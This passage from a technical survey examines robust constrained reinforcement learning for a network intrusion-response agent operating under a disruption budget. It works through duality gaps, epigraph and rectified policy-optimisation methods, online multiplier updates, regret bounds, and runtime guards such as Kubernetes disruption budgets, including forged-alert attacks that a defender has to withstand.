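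Rectangular sets are less suited to representing limits on the attacker's total effort. An attacker who can forge 30 alerts per episode must choose when to use them, but a rectangular set that allows a forged alert at one step allows one at all 500 steps. To keep within an average of 20 isolations, a stationary policy could then isolate after at most 4% of strong alerts, compared with 50% if the designer could state the limit of 30. Adding the number of forgeries so far to the state would express the limit, but the agent can't observe that number.

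*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes two looser structures that remain tractable. In an *s-rectangular* set, the attacker chooses independently for each state but must choose for all of the agent's actions together. In an *r-rectangular* set, each transition is a mixture of r underlying factors, and the attacker varies each factor independently. Changing one factor affects many states at once, which is closer to a change of tactics.

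Without any such structure, even calculating the worst-case cost of a given policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem. With a short list of environments, a designer can evaluate a policy by testing it in each one. But finding a nearly optimal policy is still NP-hard in general, as proved in the 2026 paper.

### A duality gap with two states

Lagrangian training relies on strong duality, which ordinary CMDPs have because a single set of transition probabilities determines both reward and cost. Ma and colleagues found a two-state robust CMDP in which strong duality fails.

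The first state can represent a server in service, and the second can represent the same server down for patching. While the server is in service, the agent can leave it alone or request a patch. A request fails with probability p, and otherwise the server goes down for one step and then returns. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in service. The constraint is a minimum amount of patching, where each step of patching counts as 1. A minimum works like a budget with the inequality reversed.

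Let γ = 0.5, and let x be the probability that the agent requests a patch when the server is in service. The two expected totals are

service = 4 / (2 + x(1 − p)) and patching = 2x(1 − p) / (2 + x(1 − p)).

For any single value of p, they add up to 2, because the server is always either in service or being patched. The possible combinations therefore lie on a straight line, and there is no duality gap.

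Now suppose that p can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. The worst case for service is p = 0.25, when most requests succeed and take the server down. The worst case for patching is p = 0.75, when most requests fail. Each total under its own worst case is

service = 16 / (8 + 3x) and patching = 2x / (8 + x).

| Probability of requesting a patch | Worst-case service | Worst-case patching |
|---|---|---|
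| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 8/19 (about 0.42) | 19/11 (about 1.727) | 0.1 |
| 1 | 16/11 (about 1.455) | 2/9 (about 0.222) |

If the constraint requires at least 0.1 of patching, the best policy uses x = 8/19 and achieves 19/11. The dual value is higher. If v is the worst-case patching, the best worst-case service is (2 − v)/(1 + v), a curve that sags below the straight line between its endpoints. The Lagrangian method can find only the line, which at v = 0.1 has a height of 193/110, or about 1.755. The duality gap is 193/110 − 19/11 = 3/110, or about 0.027. (Ma and colleagues' own numerical illustration requires a patching total of 1, which no policy can meet, because the maximum is 2/9.)

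The gap is less than 2% of the value, but its effect on training is larger. The optimal multiplier is 27/11, or about 2.45. At this multiplier, never requesting a patch and always requesting one both give a Lagrangian of 1.755, while the correct policy gives only 1.727. Gradient steps therefore push the policy away from the correct one and towards one of the extremes. A developer who deploys the final checkpoint may get a policy that never requests a patch, or one that always does and loses 16% of the achievable service.

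This is worse than the difficulty with an ordinary CMDP, where the correct policy ties with others for the best Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, so the method may miss it but does not rank it lower. The robust version of the alert example has no gap either, because the agent's actions do not affect later alerts and the worst-case value and cost are both linear in x and y. Ma and colleagues add that a gap does not prove that every primal-dual algorithm fails.

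### Conflicting gradients

Even when the optimal multiplier leads to the right policy, gradient steps may not find that policy. In an ordinary CMDP, reward minus λ times cost is the reward of a standard decision problem, which policy gradients can solve under mild conditions. In a robust CMDP, the reward comes from one environment and the cost from another, so the combination need not correspond to any single decision problem.

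In 2024, Kitamura and colleagues constructed a case with only two environments. Starting from a certain policy, switching to another action improves the objective in the first environment but worsens the constraint in the second. The two gradients cancel, so training stops, although a very different policy would be much better. This can happen even at the optimal multiplier. They prove that for any discount γ, there is a problem of this kind in which the trapped policy falls short of the best Lagrangian value by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99, that is about 18.6 points on a scale that runs to 100.

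Wang and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that strong duality might fail. The usual proof averages occupancy measures, and they found a robust problem in which no policy produces such an average. They still used a primal-dual loop, but with the correct gradient of each worst-case value, whereas earlier methods had ignored how the worst environment changes with the policy. The loop provably approaches a point where the gradient vanishes. The resulting policy meets the constraint in every environment in the set, but it may be far from the best policy that does.

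Strong duality holds again if the agent may draw one policy at random at the start of each episode. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves this under the Slater condition. In the server example, the agent would always request patches in 45% of episodes and never request one in the other 55%. The worst-case patching is then 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1, and the worst-case service is 193/110, which closes the duality gap. But more than half of the episodes have no patching, the same drawback as with once-per-episode mixtures in an ordinary CMDP.

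The mixture also leaves the agent with the hard problem of finding the best policy for each multiplier during training. Zhang and colleagues solve this problem for one kind of uncertainty set, *R-contamination*, in which transitions follow the simulator except that a fixed share R of the probability can go to any states. They tested the method on a car-racing task. They also show that the usual approach, picking the best action separately in each state, does not work for general uncertainty sets.

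### The epigraph form and binary search

The 2024 paper by Kitamura and colleagues avoids adding the two gradients by turning the objective into another constraint, a reformulation called the *epigraph form* of the problem.

1. Guess a worst-case reward y.
2. Find the policy that minimises the larger of two numbers, its reward shortfall below y and its excess over the budget.
3. If the result is zero or less, some policy achieves y within the budget, so raise the guess. Otherwise lower it. Each guess halves the remaining range.

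In the server example, the search starts with a range from 0 to 2. The guesses 1 and 1.5 succeed, but 1.75 fails, even though it looks achievable from the dual value of 1.755. After 11 guesses, the range around the true optimum of 1.727 is less than 0.001 wide. In step 2, each gradient step improves only whichever number is currently worse, so opposing gradients never cancel.

The researchers claimed that their algorithm always finds a nearly optimal policy, but have since withdrawn this claim. According to an erratum, their proof that step 2 cannot get stuck relied on a false identity. The 2026 paper, which has the same lead author, gives a counterexample with three states and two environments, in which gradient steps stay near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 although another policy has a cost of only 0.1. The binary search is still valid if the designer has a reliable way to carry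 out step 2.

No polynomial-time algorithm can fully repair this unless P = NP. Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2026 that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any policy meets all the constraints, including when the set is (s, a)-rectangular. Their proof turns a logic puzzle with many conditions into a robust CMDP with one constraint per condition, so that some policy meets every constraint exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The proof therefore does not settle how hard the problem is with one disruption budget, or with three like Silva's.

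In the 2024 experiments, the epigraph method quickly found policies that met all five constraints and performed well, while the Lagrangian methods failed to find an acceptable policy in some settings. The tests used small, randomly generated environments and ten random seeds. They show that the epigraph method can work without its guarantee, but they don't show that it would work on a network.

### Rectified robust policy optimisation

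Ma and colleagues' alternative, *rectified robust policy optimisation* (RRPO), also avoids multipliers. It extends CRPO, the algorithm from the robot experiments that switches between lowering cost and raising reward. In each round, RRPO estimates the worst-case reward and the worst-case value of each constraint, then does one of three things.

- If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a tolerance δ, RRPO improves that constraint alone.
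- If the constraints hold but the reward is more than δ below the best recorded so far, it improves the reward.
- If neither is the case, it saves the policy as the current best and makes its reward the new target.

The algorithm outputs a saved policy, so a late oscillation cannot replace it with a worse one. As printed, the third branch does not change the policy, so with exact estimates the algorithm would keep saving the same one. A working version presumably also takes a step to improve the reward in that branch, as CRPO does.

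The theorem bounds both the reward loss and the constraint violation after T rounds by a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the diameter of the uncertainty set. This diameter is the largest total variation distance between any two of the set's transition models for the same state and action. More training does not reduce the second term. The first version of the paper left this term out, and Ma and colleagues added it after discussion on the reviewing site OpenReview exposed an error in the proof.

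The correction matters for security because c grows with the attacker's freedom. If an attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 can always degrade services instead of doing so a quarter of the time, c is at least 0.75. The permitted excess over the budget is then a multiple of 0.75, and more training does not reduce it. The theorem also assumes that the agent visits every state with at least some minimum probability under any policy and its worst environment.

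The tests were small. On a 4-by-6 grid, RRPO learned a longer but safer path, while CRPO took the shortest path and risked breaking the constraint when the ground was slippery. In Mountain Car, a standard control problem, the researchers penalised speeds above a limit and raised gravity by a fifth. RRPO then incurred a much lower penalty than CRPO. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with an energy limit, RRPO earned more reward than a robust primal-dual method. None of these environments had an opponent that reacted to the policy.

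### A single objective without the search

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, drop the binary search. They state the whole problem as minimising costs, so J₀ is the worst-case cost to minimise and J₁ is the worst-case cost under the budget d, and their method minimises

max{ J₀ / λ, J₁ − d }.

Here λ is a large number that stays fixed during training. When the policy is over budget by more than J₀/λ, the second term is larger, so training reduces the violation. When the policy is within budget, the second term is at most zero, so training reduces J₀.

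If the optimal policy stays below the budget by a known margin ξ, the method finds a policy that is within the budget and at most ε worse than the optimum, after a number of iterations proportional to 1/(ε²ξ²). But the optimal policy normally has no such margin, as in the server example, where it meets the patching requirement exactly. Without a margin, the policy found may exceed the budget by up to ε, and the number of iterations is proportional to 1/ε⁴. A designer could compensate for this possible violation by lowering the budget by ε before training.

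The theorem also assumes that γp ≤ βp₀ for some β below 1, where p₀ is the simulator's probability of a transition and p is its probability in any environment in the set. This rules out most attacks, because no transition can be more than 1/γ times as likely as in the simulator. In the alert example with γ = 0.99, the rate of strong alerts could rise from 0.02 to at most about 0.0202, but the attacker discussed above raises it to 0.08. The proof also assumes that a single policy is optimal for the combined objective from every starting state. Ganguly and colleagues did not enforce these conditions in their experiments and still got good results, so the method may work in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

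Their main tests used a river-crossing problem with 6 states and a random environment with 15 states and 20 actions. Their method was the only one to meet the constraint in the river problem, and it took 49 seconds, compared with 191 to 290 seconds for the epigraph method, depending on the discount. It was also the only one to meet the constraint in a cart-balancing task with function approximation. The river problem and the random environment are about the size of the replica controller in TOLERANCE and far smaller than CAGE Challenge 4.

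### The attacker as a player

The worst environment in an uncertainty set can also be seen as an opponent's choice. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, links (s, a)-rectangular models to games with perfect information, in which the attacker responds after seeing the agent's action, and s-rectangular models to games in which both sides move at once.

In these games, the opponent can do anything the set allows and aims only to make the agent do badly. A real attacker also has its own objectives and limits, such as stealing data without raising more than a few alerts. Altman and Shwartz developed the theory of *constrained Markov games*, in which each player optimises its own objective subject to its own limits. They gave conditions under which such a game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies, where no player can do better by changing only its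 own strategy. The main condition is that each player can meet its limits with a margin whatever the others do. A response agent can always meet this condition for its disruption budget by doing nothing.

An equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee than a robust CMDP. The defender's budget holds against the attacker's equilibrium strategy, and an attacker with the assumed objective gains nothing by deviating. But if the designer assumed a data thief and the attacker instead wants to cause disruption, the attacker may well deviate, and the equilibrium then does not bound the cost.

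In large problems, designers approximate the opponent by training one. Bossens' adversary, for example, learns transition probabilities that lower the policy's reward minus λ times its cost, so a single environment is used as the worst case for both reward and cost. In the server example, such an adversary would make patch requests fail when λ is above 1 and succeed when λ is below 1. The value of λ therefore determines whether training tests the constraint or the reward, and a policy that withstands this adversary may still exceed its budget in the environment that is worst for cost alone.

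In Bossens' uncertainty set, the allowed distance from the estimated transitions for each state and action shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. With 14 states, 2 actions and 95% confidence, 1,000 observations of each pair allow about 9% of the probability to move to different next states, and 100,000 observations allow only 0.9%. This makes sense for estimation errors, but more data about past attackers does not restrict what a new one can do. For an adaptive attacker, the designer has to base the size of the set on what an intruder could physically change.

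A trained attacker also gives only a lower bound on the worst case. If P̂ is the environment it creates, then

V_c(π, P̂) ≤ max_{P ∈ 𝒫} V_c(π, P),

and the budget needs a limit on the right-hand side. In the alert example, suppose the designer trains the agent against an attacker who makes every strong alert look weak. The agent sees 50 weak alerts per episode, learns to isolate after 40% of them, and meets the budget of 20 exactly. It never sees a strong alert in training, so nothing determines how it responds to one. If it isolates after all of them, an attacker who simply stops disguising his intrusions causes 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 26 isolations on average. The agent passes its test against the cleverer attacker and exceeds its budget against the naive one.

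Training against several attackers raises the lower bound but does not give an upper bound. The robots trained under one attack often exceeded their limits under another, and one CAGE Challenge 4 defender did better against a learned attacker than against the default script. The designer can use the step-by-step formula above to calculate the true worst case for a frozen policy in a small model with a rectangular set, but in a simulator the size of CAGE Challenge 4 has only the lower bound given by the strongest attacker found so far.

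## Adjusting the multiplier during deployment

The obvious remedy for a frozen policy that overspends is to keep running the multiplier update after deployment, on the live network:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where C is the disruption cost of the latest real episode. The update then reacts to whatever the attacker provokes, including tactics that the simulator never contained.

Changing λ has no effect on an ordinary frozen network, so the policy must be designed to respond to it. One option is to train a policy that takes λ as an input, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do. Another is to keep retraining the policy on recent episodes. Retraining can also correct outdated assumptions about which alerts matter, but it requires an estimate of the damage that each isolation prevented. Software can count isolations immediately, but the damage estimate may be delayed for days while an analyst establishes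 whether the alert was real.

### A frozen policy with a moving multiplier

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested a third option, called A-Lag. Its network stays frozen and adapts to a new task by reading the history of its own episodes. A-Lag also predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action and reweights the network's choices:

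π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−λĉ(a)).

The multiplier starts at zero and changes after every episode.

For a response agent, ĉ is 1 for isolating and 0 for waiting, so the odds of isolating are divided by e^λ. Here λ changes log-odds and is not measured in units of reward. Suppose a policy network isolates after 99% of strong alerts and 25% of weak ones, and an attacker forges 30 strong alerts per episode. At λ = 4.6, the network isolates after half of the strong alerts and almost none of the weak ones, which brings the average back to about 20 isolations per episode. If the network gave isolation a probability of exactly 1, no value of λ would change its choice.

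Kwon and colleagues used five simulated tasks, such as running under an unknown speed limit, with 10 to 50 episodes per deployment. Adjusting λ lowered the violation rate in all five compared with holding it at zero, though sometimes only slightly. For a four-legged robot, the rate fell from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the average excess over budget rose from 1.56 to 2.23 units because the remaining violations were larger. The researchers state that the method does not guarantee staying within budget. The unknown speed limits stayed fixed during each deployment, so the tests did not include an opponent who reacted to λ.

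### The telescoping bound

A simple calculation limits how far any such loop can overspend. The maximum with zero can only raise λ, so each update satisfies

λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + η(C_k − d).

Rearranging gives C_k − d ≤ (λ_{k+1} − λ_k)/η. Adding this up over K episodes cancels every intermediate λ, and leaves

Σ (C_k − d) ≤ (λ_{K+1} − λ₁)/η.

The total overspend is at most the rise in λ divided by the step size. This holds for any attacker and any policy, because the derivation uses only the update rule. If λ stays below some ceiling, the average overspend per episode shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes K grows.

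The bound doesn't establish that such a ceiling exists. The policy has to reduce its spending once λ is high enough; if it doesn't respond to λ, both sides of the bound can grow without limit. Imposing a ceiling in software doesn't solve this, because the first inequality fails when λ is held at a maximum, and the agent can then exceed the budget in every later episode without raising λ.

### The forged-alert attack, episode by episode

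In the earlier attack with 30 forged strong alerts per episode, isolating after one of the 40 strong alerts is worth only 12.5 on average. Suppose that retraining has already taught the policy this new value, that λ starts at 5 with η = 0.07, and that the agent ignores weak alerts. It still isolates after all 40 strong alerts, because 12.5 is more than 5. Each episode goes 20 units over budget and raises λ by 1.4:

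5 → 6.4 → 7.8 → 9.2 → 10.6 → 12.0 → 13.4.

Spending falls only when λ passes 12.5, after six episodes and 120 units of overspend. The telescoping bound also gives an overspend of (13.4 − 5)/0.07 = 120 units.

A frozen policy that takes λ as an input does much worse. It learned in the simulator that isolating on a strong alert is worth 50, so it keeps isolating until λ passes 50. By then, 33 episodes have passed and the policy has exceeded the disruption budget by 660 units.

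Once λ reaches 13.4, the retrained agent ignores every alert, including those from real intrusions. Because that episode has no isolations, λ falls by 1.4 to 12.0, and the agent again isolates after all 40 strong alerts. From then on, episodes alternate between 40 isolations and none, for an average of exactly 20. If the attacker's behaviour stays the same, the average value is 250, the best possible within the budget.

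An attacker who watches machines go offline can recognise this pattern and save all real intrusions for the inactive episodes. Half of the 10 ordinary strong alerts per episode come from real intrusions, which makes 10 intrusions in every two episodes. The attacker forges 35 alerts in the active episode and 25 in the inactive one, which keeps the number of strong alerts at 40 in both. The agent then isolates 40 machines in the active episode without stopping an intrusion and ignores all 10 intrusions in the inactive one, so it prevents no damage. Its average disruption is still 20, and a strong alert is still worth 12.5 on average, so neither checking the budget nor retraining on pooled data would reveal the problem.

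### Faster steps

A larger η shortens the initial period over budget. With η above 0.375, a single episode of 40 isolations raises λ from 5 to above 12.5, so the retrained agent exceeds the disruption budget by a total of 20 units instead of 120 before it first cuts back. No step size can prevent the first over-budget episode, because the update comes after it.

However, large steps cause problems even without an attack. With η = 7, the multiplier cycles through 0, 210 and 70, so the agent isolates on every alert in one episode and on none in the next two, and its average value falls from 550 to 233. In this example, a step below about 1.5 avoids this because λ then never rises above 50 when there is no attack.

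But even a step of 1.4 gives an attacker a way to switch off the defence. Suppose the attacker forges a strong alert at all 500 steps of one episode, and the frozen policy, which takes λ as an input, isolates every time. λ then rises from 5 to 677. It can fall by at most 28 per episode, so the agent ignores all alerts for the next 23 episodes. With η = 0.07, the same burst raises λ only to 38.6, and the agent continues to isolate on strong alerts. The smaller step therefore withstands a short burst better, but it lets the agent exceed the disruption budget for far longer in a sustained attack.

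Capping λ at, say, 49 would stop it from suppressing responses to strong alerts, but the telescoping bound would no longer hold. Kwon and colleagues make a similar compromise by capping λ at the largest tested value that keeps the reward in training tasks above 75% of its level at λ = 0.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes comparing how fast the environment is forecast to change with how fast the agent can safely adapt. If the forecast change is faster, the method calls for stronger safety intervention instead of ordinary learning. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) reports fewer violations with constraints that adapt to current and predicted conditions than with fixed ones. Both methods depend on predictions, and an attacker can try to make the change unpredictable.

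### The 2009 impossibility result

Better learning rules can't entirely remove the conflict between reward and budget. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) studied a repeated game in which a learner wants a high average reward while keeping an average cost within a limit. It compared the learner with the fixed, possibly random choice that, in hindsight, would have earned the most within the limit, given how often the opponent made each move.

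Their counterexample has only two choices per player. In the terms of a response agent, it looks like this:

| | Quiet round | Noisy round |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Reward 1, cost 1 below the limit | Reward 1, cost 1 above the limit |
| Hold back | Reward 0, cost 1 below the limit | Reward −1, cost 1 below the limit |

If at most half of the rounds are noisy, always acting meets the limit on average and earns 1 per round. To exploit this, the opponent plays noisy rounds until the learner has acted in at most three quarters of all rounds so far, then plays an equal number of quiet rounds, and repeats.

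If the learner never holds back that much, the noisy rounds continue forever and it breaks the limit. If it does hold back, exactly half of the rounds in each cycle turn out to be noisy, so always acting would have been allowed, but the learner can't know during the noisy rounds whether quiet ones will follow. By the end of the cycle it has acted in at most 7/8 of the rounds and earned at most 7/8 per round. The shortfall of 1/8 per round recurs in every cycle, however long the game lasts.

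Mannor and colleagues also found that a learner can guarantee the *convex hull* of the hindsight reward, which is the highest convex curve that nowhere exceeds it. Here that curve is 1 − q, where q is the share of noisy rounds. When half of the rounds are noisy, the learner can guarantee only 0.5, compared with 1 in hindsight. Mannor and colleagues proved that no continuous guarantee can be higher when there is a single constraint. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) extends this limit to discontinuous guarantees.

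### What later theory guarantees

Later work measures a learner by its *regret*, the total reward it loses relative to a benchmark policy, and by its total violation of the budget. A bound is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, so the average per episode tends to zero. The 2009 result rules out sublinear bounds on both at once when an adversary chooses the costs and the benchmark only has to meet the budget on average. Researchers have therefore weakened the adversary or the benchmark.

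*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) limits how much the environment may change. Its *variation budget* B adds up the changes in rewards, costs, transitions and the best policy from each episode to the next, and the learner must know B in advance. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) uses the *corruption* C, which measures how far each episode's average rewards and costs are from a fixed reference, summed over all episodes. The learner does not need to know C.

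"Best of both worlds" algorithms handle both random costs and costs chosen by an adversary, without needing to be told which kind they face. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such algorithm for CMDPs. In the adversarial case, it guarantees only a fraction of the best reward. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) improved the bounds with an algorithm that gives recent costs more weight when past violations exceed what chance would explain.

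A more cautious benchmark also helps. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) requires the benchmark to meet the budget over shorter windows as well as over the whole run. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) requires it to meet the budget in every episode.

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. L is the number of steps per episode. The margin ρ is how far the safest policy stays below the budget, measured over a whole episode for Germano and colleagues and at the worst single step for the 2025 algorithm.

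| Work | What may change | Reward | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei | Rewards, costs and transitions, by B in total | Regret T^(2/3) B^(1/3) | T^(2/3) B^(1/3), with cancelling |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | Rewards and costs, by C in total | Regret √T + C | √T + C, no cancelling |
| Germano and colleagues | Rewards and costs, without limit | A share ρ/(L + ρ) of the best reward within budget | √T, with cancelling |
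| Stradi and colleagues, 2025 | Rewards and costs, without limit | A share ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward without a budget | √T, with cancelling |
| Zhu and colleagues | Costs, without limit | Regret √T against a policy within budget in every episode | √T, no cancelling |

"With cancelling" means that an episode below budget offsets one above it. The alternation between 40 isolations and none then has zero violation, although every second episode uses twice the budget. Without cancelling, the same pattern accumulates 20 units of violation every two episodes. Stradi and colleagues remark in the 2024 paper that avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash.

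If an attacker changes tactics in every episode, B or C grows in proportion to T, and the guarantees in the first two rows are then no longer useful. Ding and Lavaei's algorithm also periodically resets the policy to uniformly random actions to explore the changed environment. On a live network, each reset would cause a burst of needless disruption.

The guaranteed shares of the reward are small for a response agent. In the alert example, doing nothing leaves all 20 units unused over 500 steps, so Germano and colleagues' share is 20/520, or 3.8%. The 2025 algorithm also guarantees 3.8%, but of the 700 points available without a budget, which is about 27 points. An agent that never learns and isolates after 4% of alerts gets 28. Germano and colleagues' guarantee also holds only with at least 160,000 episodes in the most favourable case, and about 2 × 10¹⁶ with the margin in this example. These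 are worst-case guarantees, and the algorithms may do far better against most attackers.

Zhu and colleagues avoid the loss of reward through their choice of benchmark. If the attacker forges an alert at every step in one episode out of thousands, the benchmark policy must still stay within budget in that episode, so it has to be nearly as cautious as the 4% policy in all the others. Their multiplier also never falls, but this is less harmful than it sounds because the multiplier penalises only the expected cost above the budget, not every isolation.

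Some algorithms can keep the expected cost within budget in every episode while they learn. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves this for rewards that an adversary chooses, but assumes that the costs come from a fixed distribution. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the same assumption.

### When the attacker controls the transitions

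Ding and Lavaei's method is the only one in the table that allows the transition probabilities to change. The transitions matter most for a response agent because the attacker's tactics determine which alerts and infections come next, whereas an isolation uses one unit of the disruption budget whoever the attacker is.

A designer can partly avoid this difficulty by treating a complete response rule, such as "isolate on strong alerts only", as a single action that the agent chooses once per episode. The attacker's behavior then appears as a change in that rule's reward and cost, which the theory allows. But the agent can choose only from the rules the designer has listed.

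Learning a full policy against arbitrary transitions is much harder, even without a budget. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) describes a game with one state and two actions per player in which the agent earns a reward only by matching the opponent's final move. The opponent picks a new random policy for each episode, so the agent can't do better than guess. In hindsight, some policy could have predicted the final move from the earlier ones. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes until there are about 2^L episodes, where L is the number of steps in each. For 500 steps, that is roughly 10¹⁵⁰ episodes.

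*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) shows that the difficulty is milder if the adversary controls the transitions at only a few fixed steps, because the regret is then exponential in the number of those steps rather than in the length of the episode. The result could apply to a system with one vulnerable stage, but an intruder on a network can usually choose when to act.

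*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) includes both a budget and an adversary who influences every transition. Its regret bound is sublinear in the number of episodes but contains a constant above 1 raised to the power of the episode length. If that constant were 1.1, a 500-step episode would multiply the bound by about 5 × 10²⁰. The algorithm also chooses the adversary's policy in each training episode, and the violation bound applies to those choices. The method can therefore be used for training in a simulator, but its bound does not cover an intruder who makes different choices after deployment.

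### Early losses and manipulated data

A sublinear bound on total violation can still allow a ruinous first week, and good averages a year later do little to make up for a week without a network. Suppose each episode lasts one hour and has a budget of 20 isolations, and the total violation after T episodes is at most 500√T isolations. Over 10,000 episodes, or about 14 months, that allows 50,000 isolations above budget, an average of only 5 per episode. If the bound applies only to the final total, all 50,000 could fall in the first 105 hours, with nearly every step ending in an isolation. If it holds after every episode, the first week can still exceed the budget by about 6,500 isolations, or 39 per hour.

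The attacker also supplies much of the data the agent learns from. An attacker who stays quiet until λ has fallen to zero can cause more disruption with the same forged-alert attack. With η = 0.07, the retrained agent at first also responds to weak alerts, and it exceeds the disruption budget by 180 units instead of 120 before λ passes 12.5.

Retraining also lets the attacker influence the agent's priorities. If the attacker forges more than 90 strong alerts per episode, the average value of isolating after a strong alert falls below 5. An agent that learns this correctly will spend its budget on weak alerts first and leave the intrusions that raise strong alerts unanswered.

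## Enforcing the budget outside the policy

A *runtime guard* is a small program that sits between the policy and the network. It tracks the remaining disruption budget b, which starts each episode at the full budget d. When the agent proposes an action with cost c, the guard allows it if c ≤ b and subtracts c from b. Otherwise the guard blocks the action, and the agent has to pick a lower-cost one or wait.

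The guard never subtracts more than the counter b holds, so b can't fall below zero. The total cost so far is always d − b, so no episode's cost can exceed d. This bound doesn't depend on the transition function, the alerts or the policy's parameters, so it holds against every attacker, including one who has a copy of the policy.

Enforcing the budget with a guard outside the policy depends on three conditions. First, the guard must know how much disruption an action will cause before allowing it, so the budget can't be measured in hours of downtime if an isolation lasts until somebody ends it. Second, every disruptive action must pass through the guard. An agent with administrator rights could respond to a refused isolation by shutting down the machine's network service with another command, and a separate playbook might reinstall machines without going through the guard. Third, the counter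 that tracks the remaining budget must be protected from tampering. An intruder who can write to it can refill the budget, or set it to zero and disable the defence without forging any alerts.

### Five agents and one remaining unit

Suppose one unit is left and five agents check the counter in the same step. Each finds b = 1, proposes an isolation that uses one unit, and gets permission. The team ends up four units over budget. Programmers call this a *race condition*. It happens because other agents can check the counter after one agent's request is checked but before its unit is subtracted.

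The fallback in Silva's CAGE Challenge 4 study can overshoot the budget because it deducts the five agents' costs only after their joint step. It also checks only whether any budget is left, not whether there is enough for the next action. This second flaw makes no difference while every action costs one unit. But if reinstalling an important server cost ten units, all five agents could each reinstall one with a single unit left, overspending by 49.

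The remedy is to reserve an action's cost before executing it. The guard handles requests one at a time, checking the budget and subtracting the cost in a single atomic operation, so only one of the five requests succeeds.

If an approved action never runs, the guard can return the unit to the budget, but it should wait for confirmation first, because returning a unit by mistake can let the system exceed the budget. Counting discarded orders against the budget, as Silva's fallback does, only wastes some of it.

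### A disruption budget in working software

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications on clusters of machines, includes a guard of this kind. It runs each copy of an application in a pod, and the application's owner can set a PodDisruptionBudget to limit how many pods may be down at once because of deliberate actions such as maintenance. In an example from Kubernetes' *Disruptions*, an application has five pods and its budget requires four to stay up, so tools may remove one at a time.

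The tools send their requests to the Eviction API. If the budget doesn't currently allow a removal, the API rejects the request with error code 429, as Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* explains. According to ahmet.im's *kubernetes evictions*, the API lowers the number of allowed disruptions atomically, so concurrent requests can't together exceed the budget. Kubernetes also records evictions that the server has processed but the program that maintains the budget has not yet detected.

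This budget refills once a replacement pod is running, so an attacker can't use up the day's allowance in the first minute. But it doesn't limit the total number of removals, so tools that keep within the budget can remove pods one after another all day.

Anyone with the necessary rights can bypass the limit by deleting a pod directly instead of using the Eviction API. The budget also doesn't limit rolling upgrades, although pods that are down during an upgrade count against it.

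Crashes also count against the budget, although no budget can prevent them. An intruder who crashes one of the five pods uses up the single permitted disruption, and the interface will then reject requests to evict another pod, even if that pod is compromised. The defender would have to bypass the budget by deleting the compromised pod directly.

### Exhausting the budget

A response agent that stops at its limit is vulnerable in a similar way. With 30 forged strong alerts per episode, the frozen policy in the alert example tries to isolate 50 times, or once every ten steps. If a guard allows only 20 isolations, the policy uses them up by about step 200. Each isolation prevents an average of 550/50 = 11 units of damage, so the 20 allowed isolations prevent about 20 × 11 = 220 units.

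That is close to 250, the highest value any policy can achieve within the budget under this attack. The timing of the forgeries matters much more. If the attacker forges 20 strong alerts at the start, the agent uses its whole budget on them, leaves every later intrusion unanswered, and the value falls to 0.

The table compares this strict cap with no guard and with a guard that releases 4 units of budget per 100 steps, with unused units expiring.

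| Guard | Value with no attack | 30 forged alerts, spread evenly | 20 forged alerts at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550 (20 isolations) | 550 (50 isolations) | 550 (40 isolations) |
| Strict cap of 20 | 502 | 220 | 0 |
| 4 units per 100 steps | 445 | 219 | 356 |

Without a guard, the opening burst of 20 forged alerts causes 20 needless isolations but the defence keeps working, whereas under a strict cap the same burst disables the defence for the rest of the episode. An organisation that fears data theft more than downtime might therefore set the cap well above the number of isolations it expects to need, so that an attacker has to forge more alerts to exhaust it.

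### What the knapsack bounds say

Better detection of forged alerts would help, but it would not eliminate the problem. Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, study a player who repeatedly chooses among several options. Each choice earns a reward and uses up some of a limited resource, and the game ends when the resource runs out. An adversary decides in advance how much each option will earn and use up in every round. The player has to decide how much of the resource to save without being able to predict later rounds.

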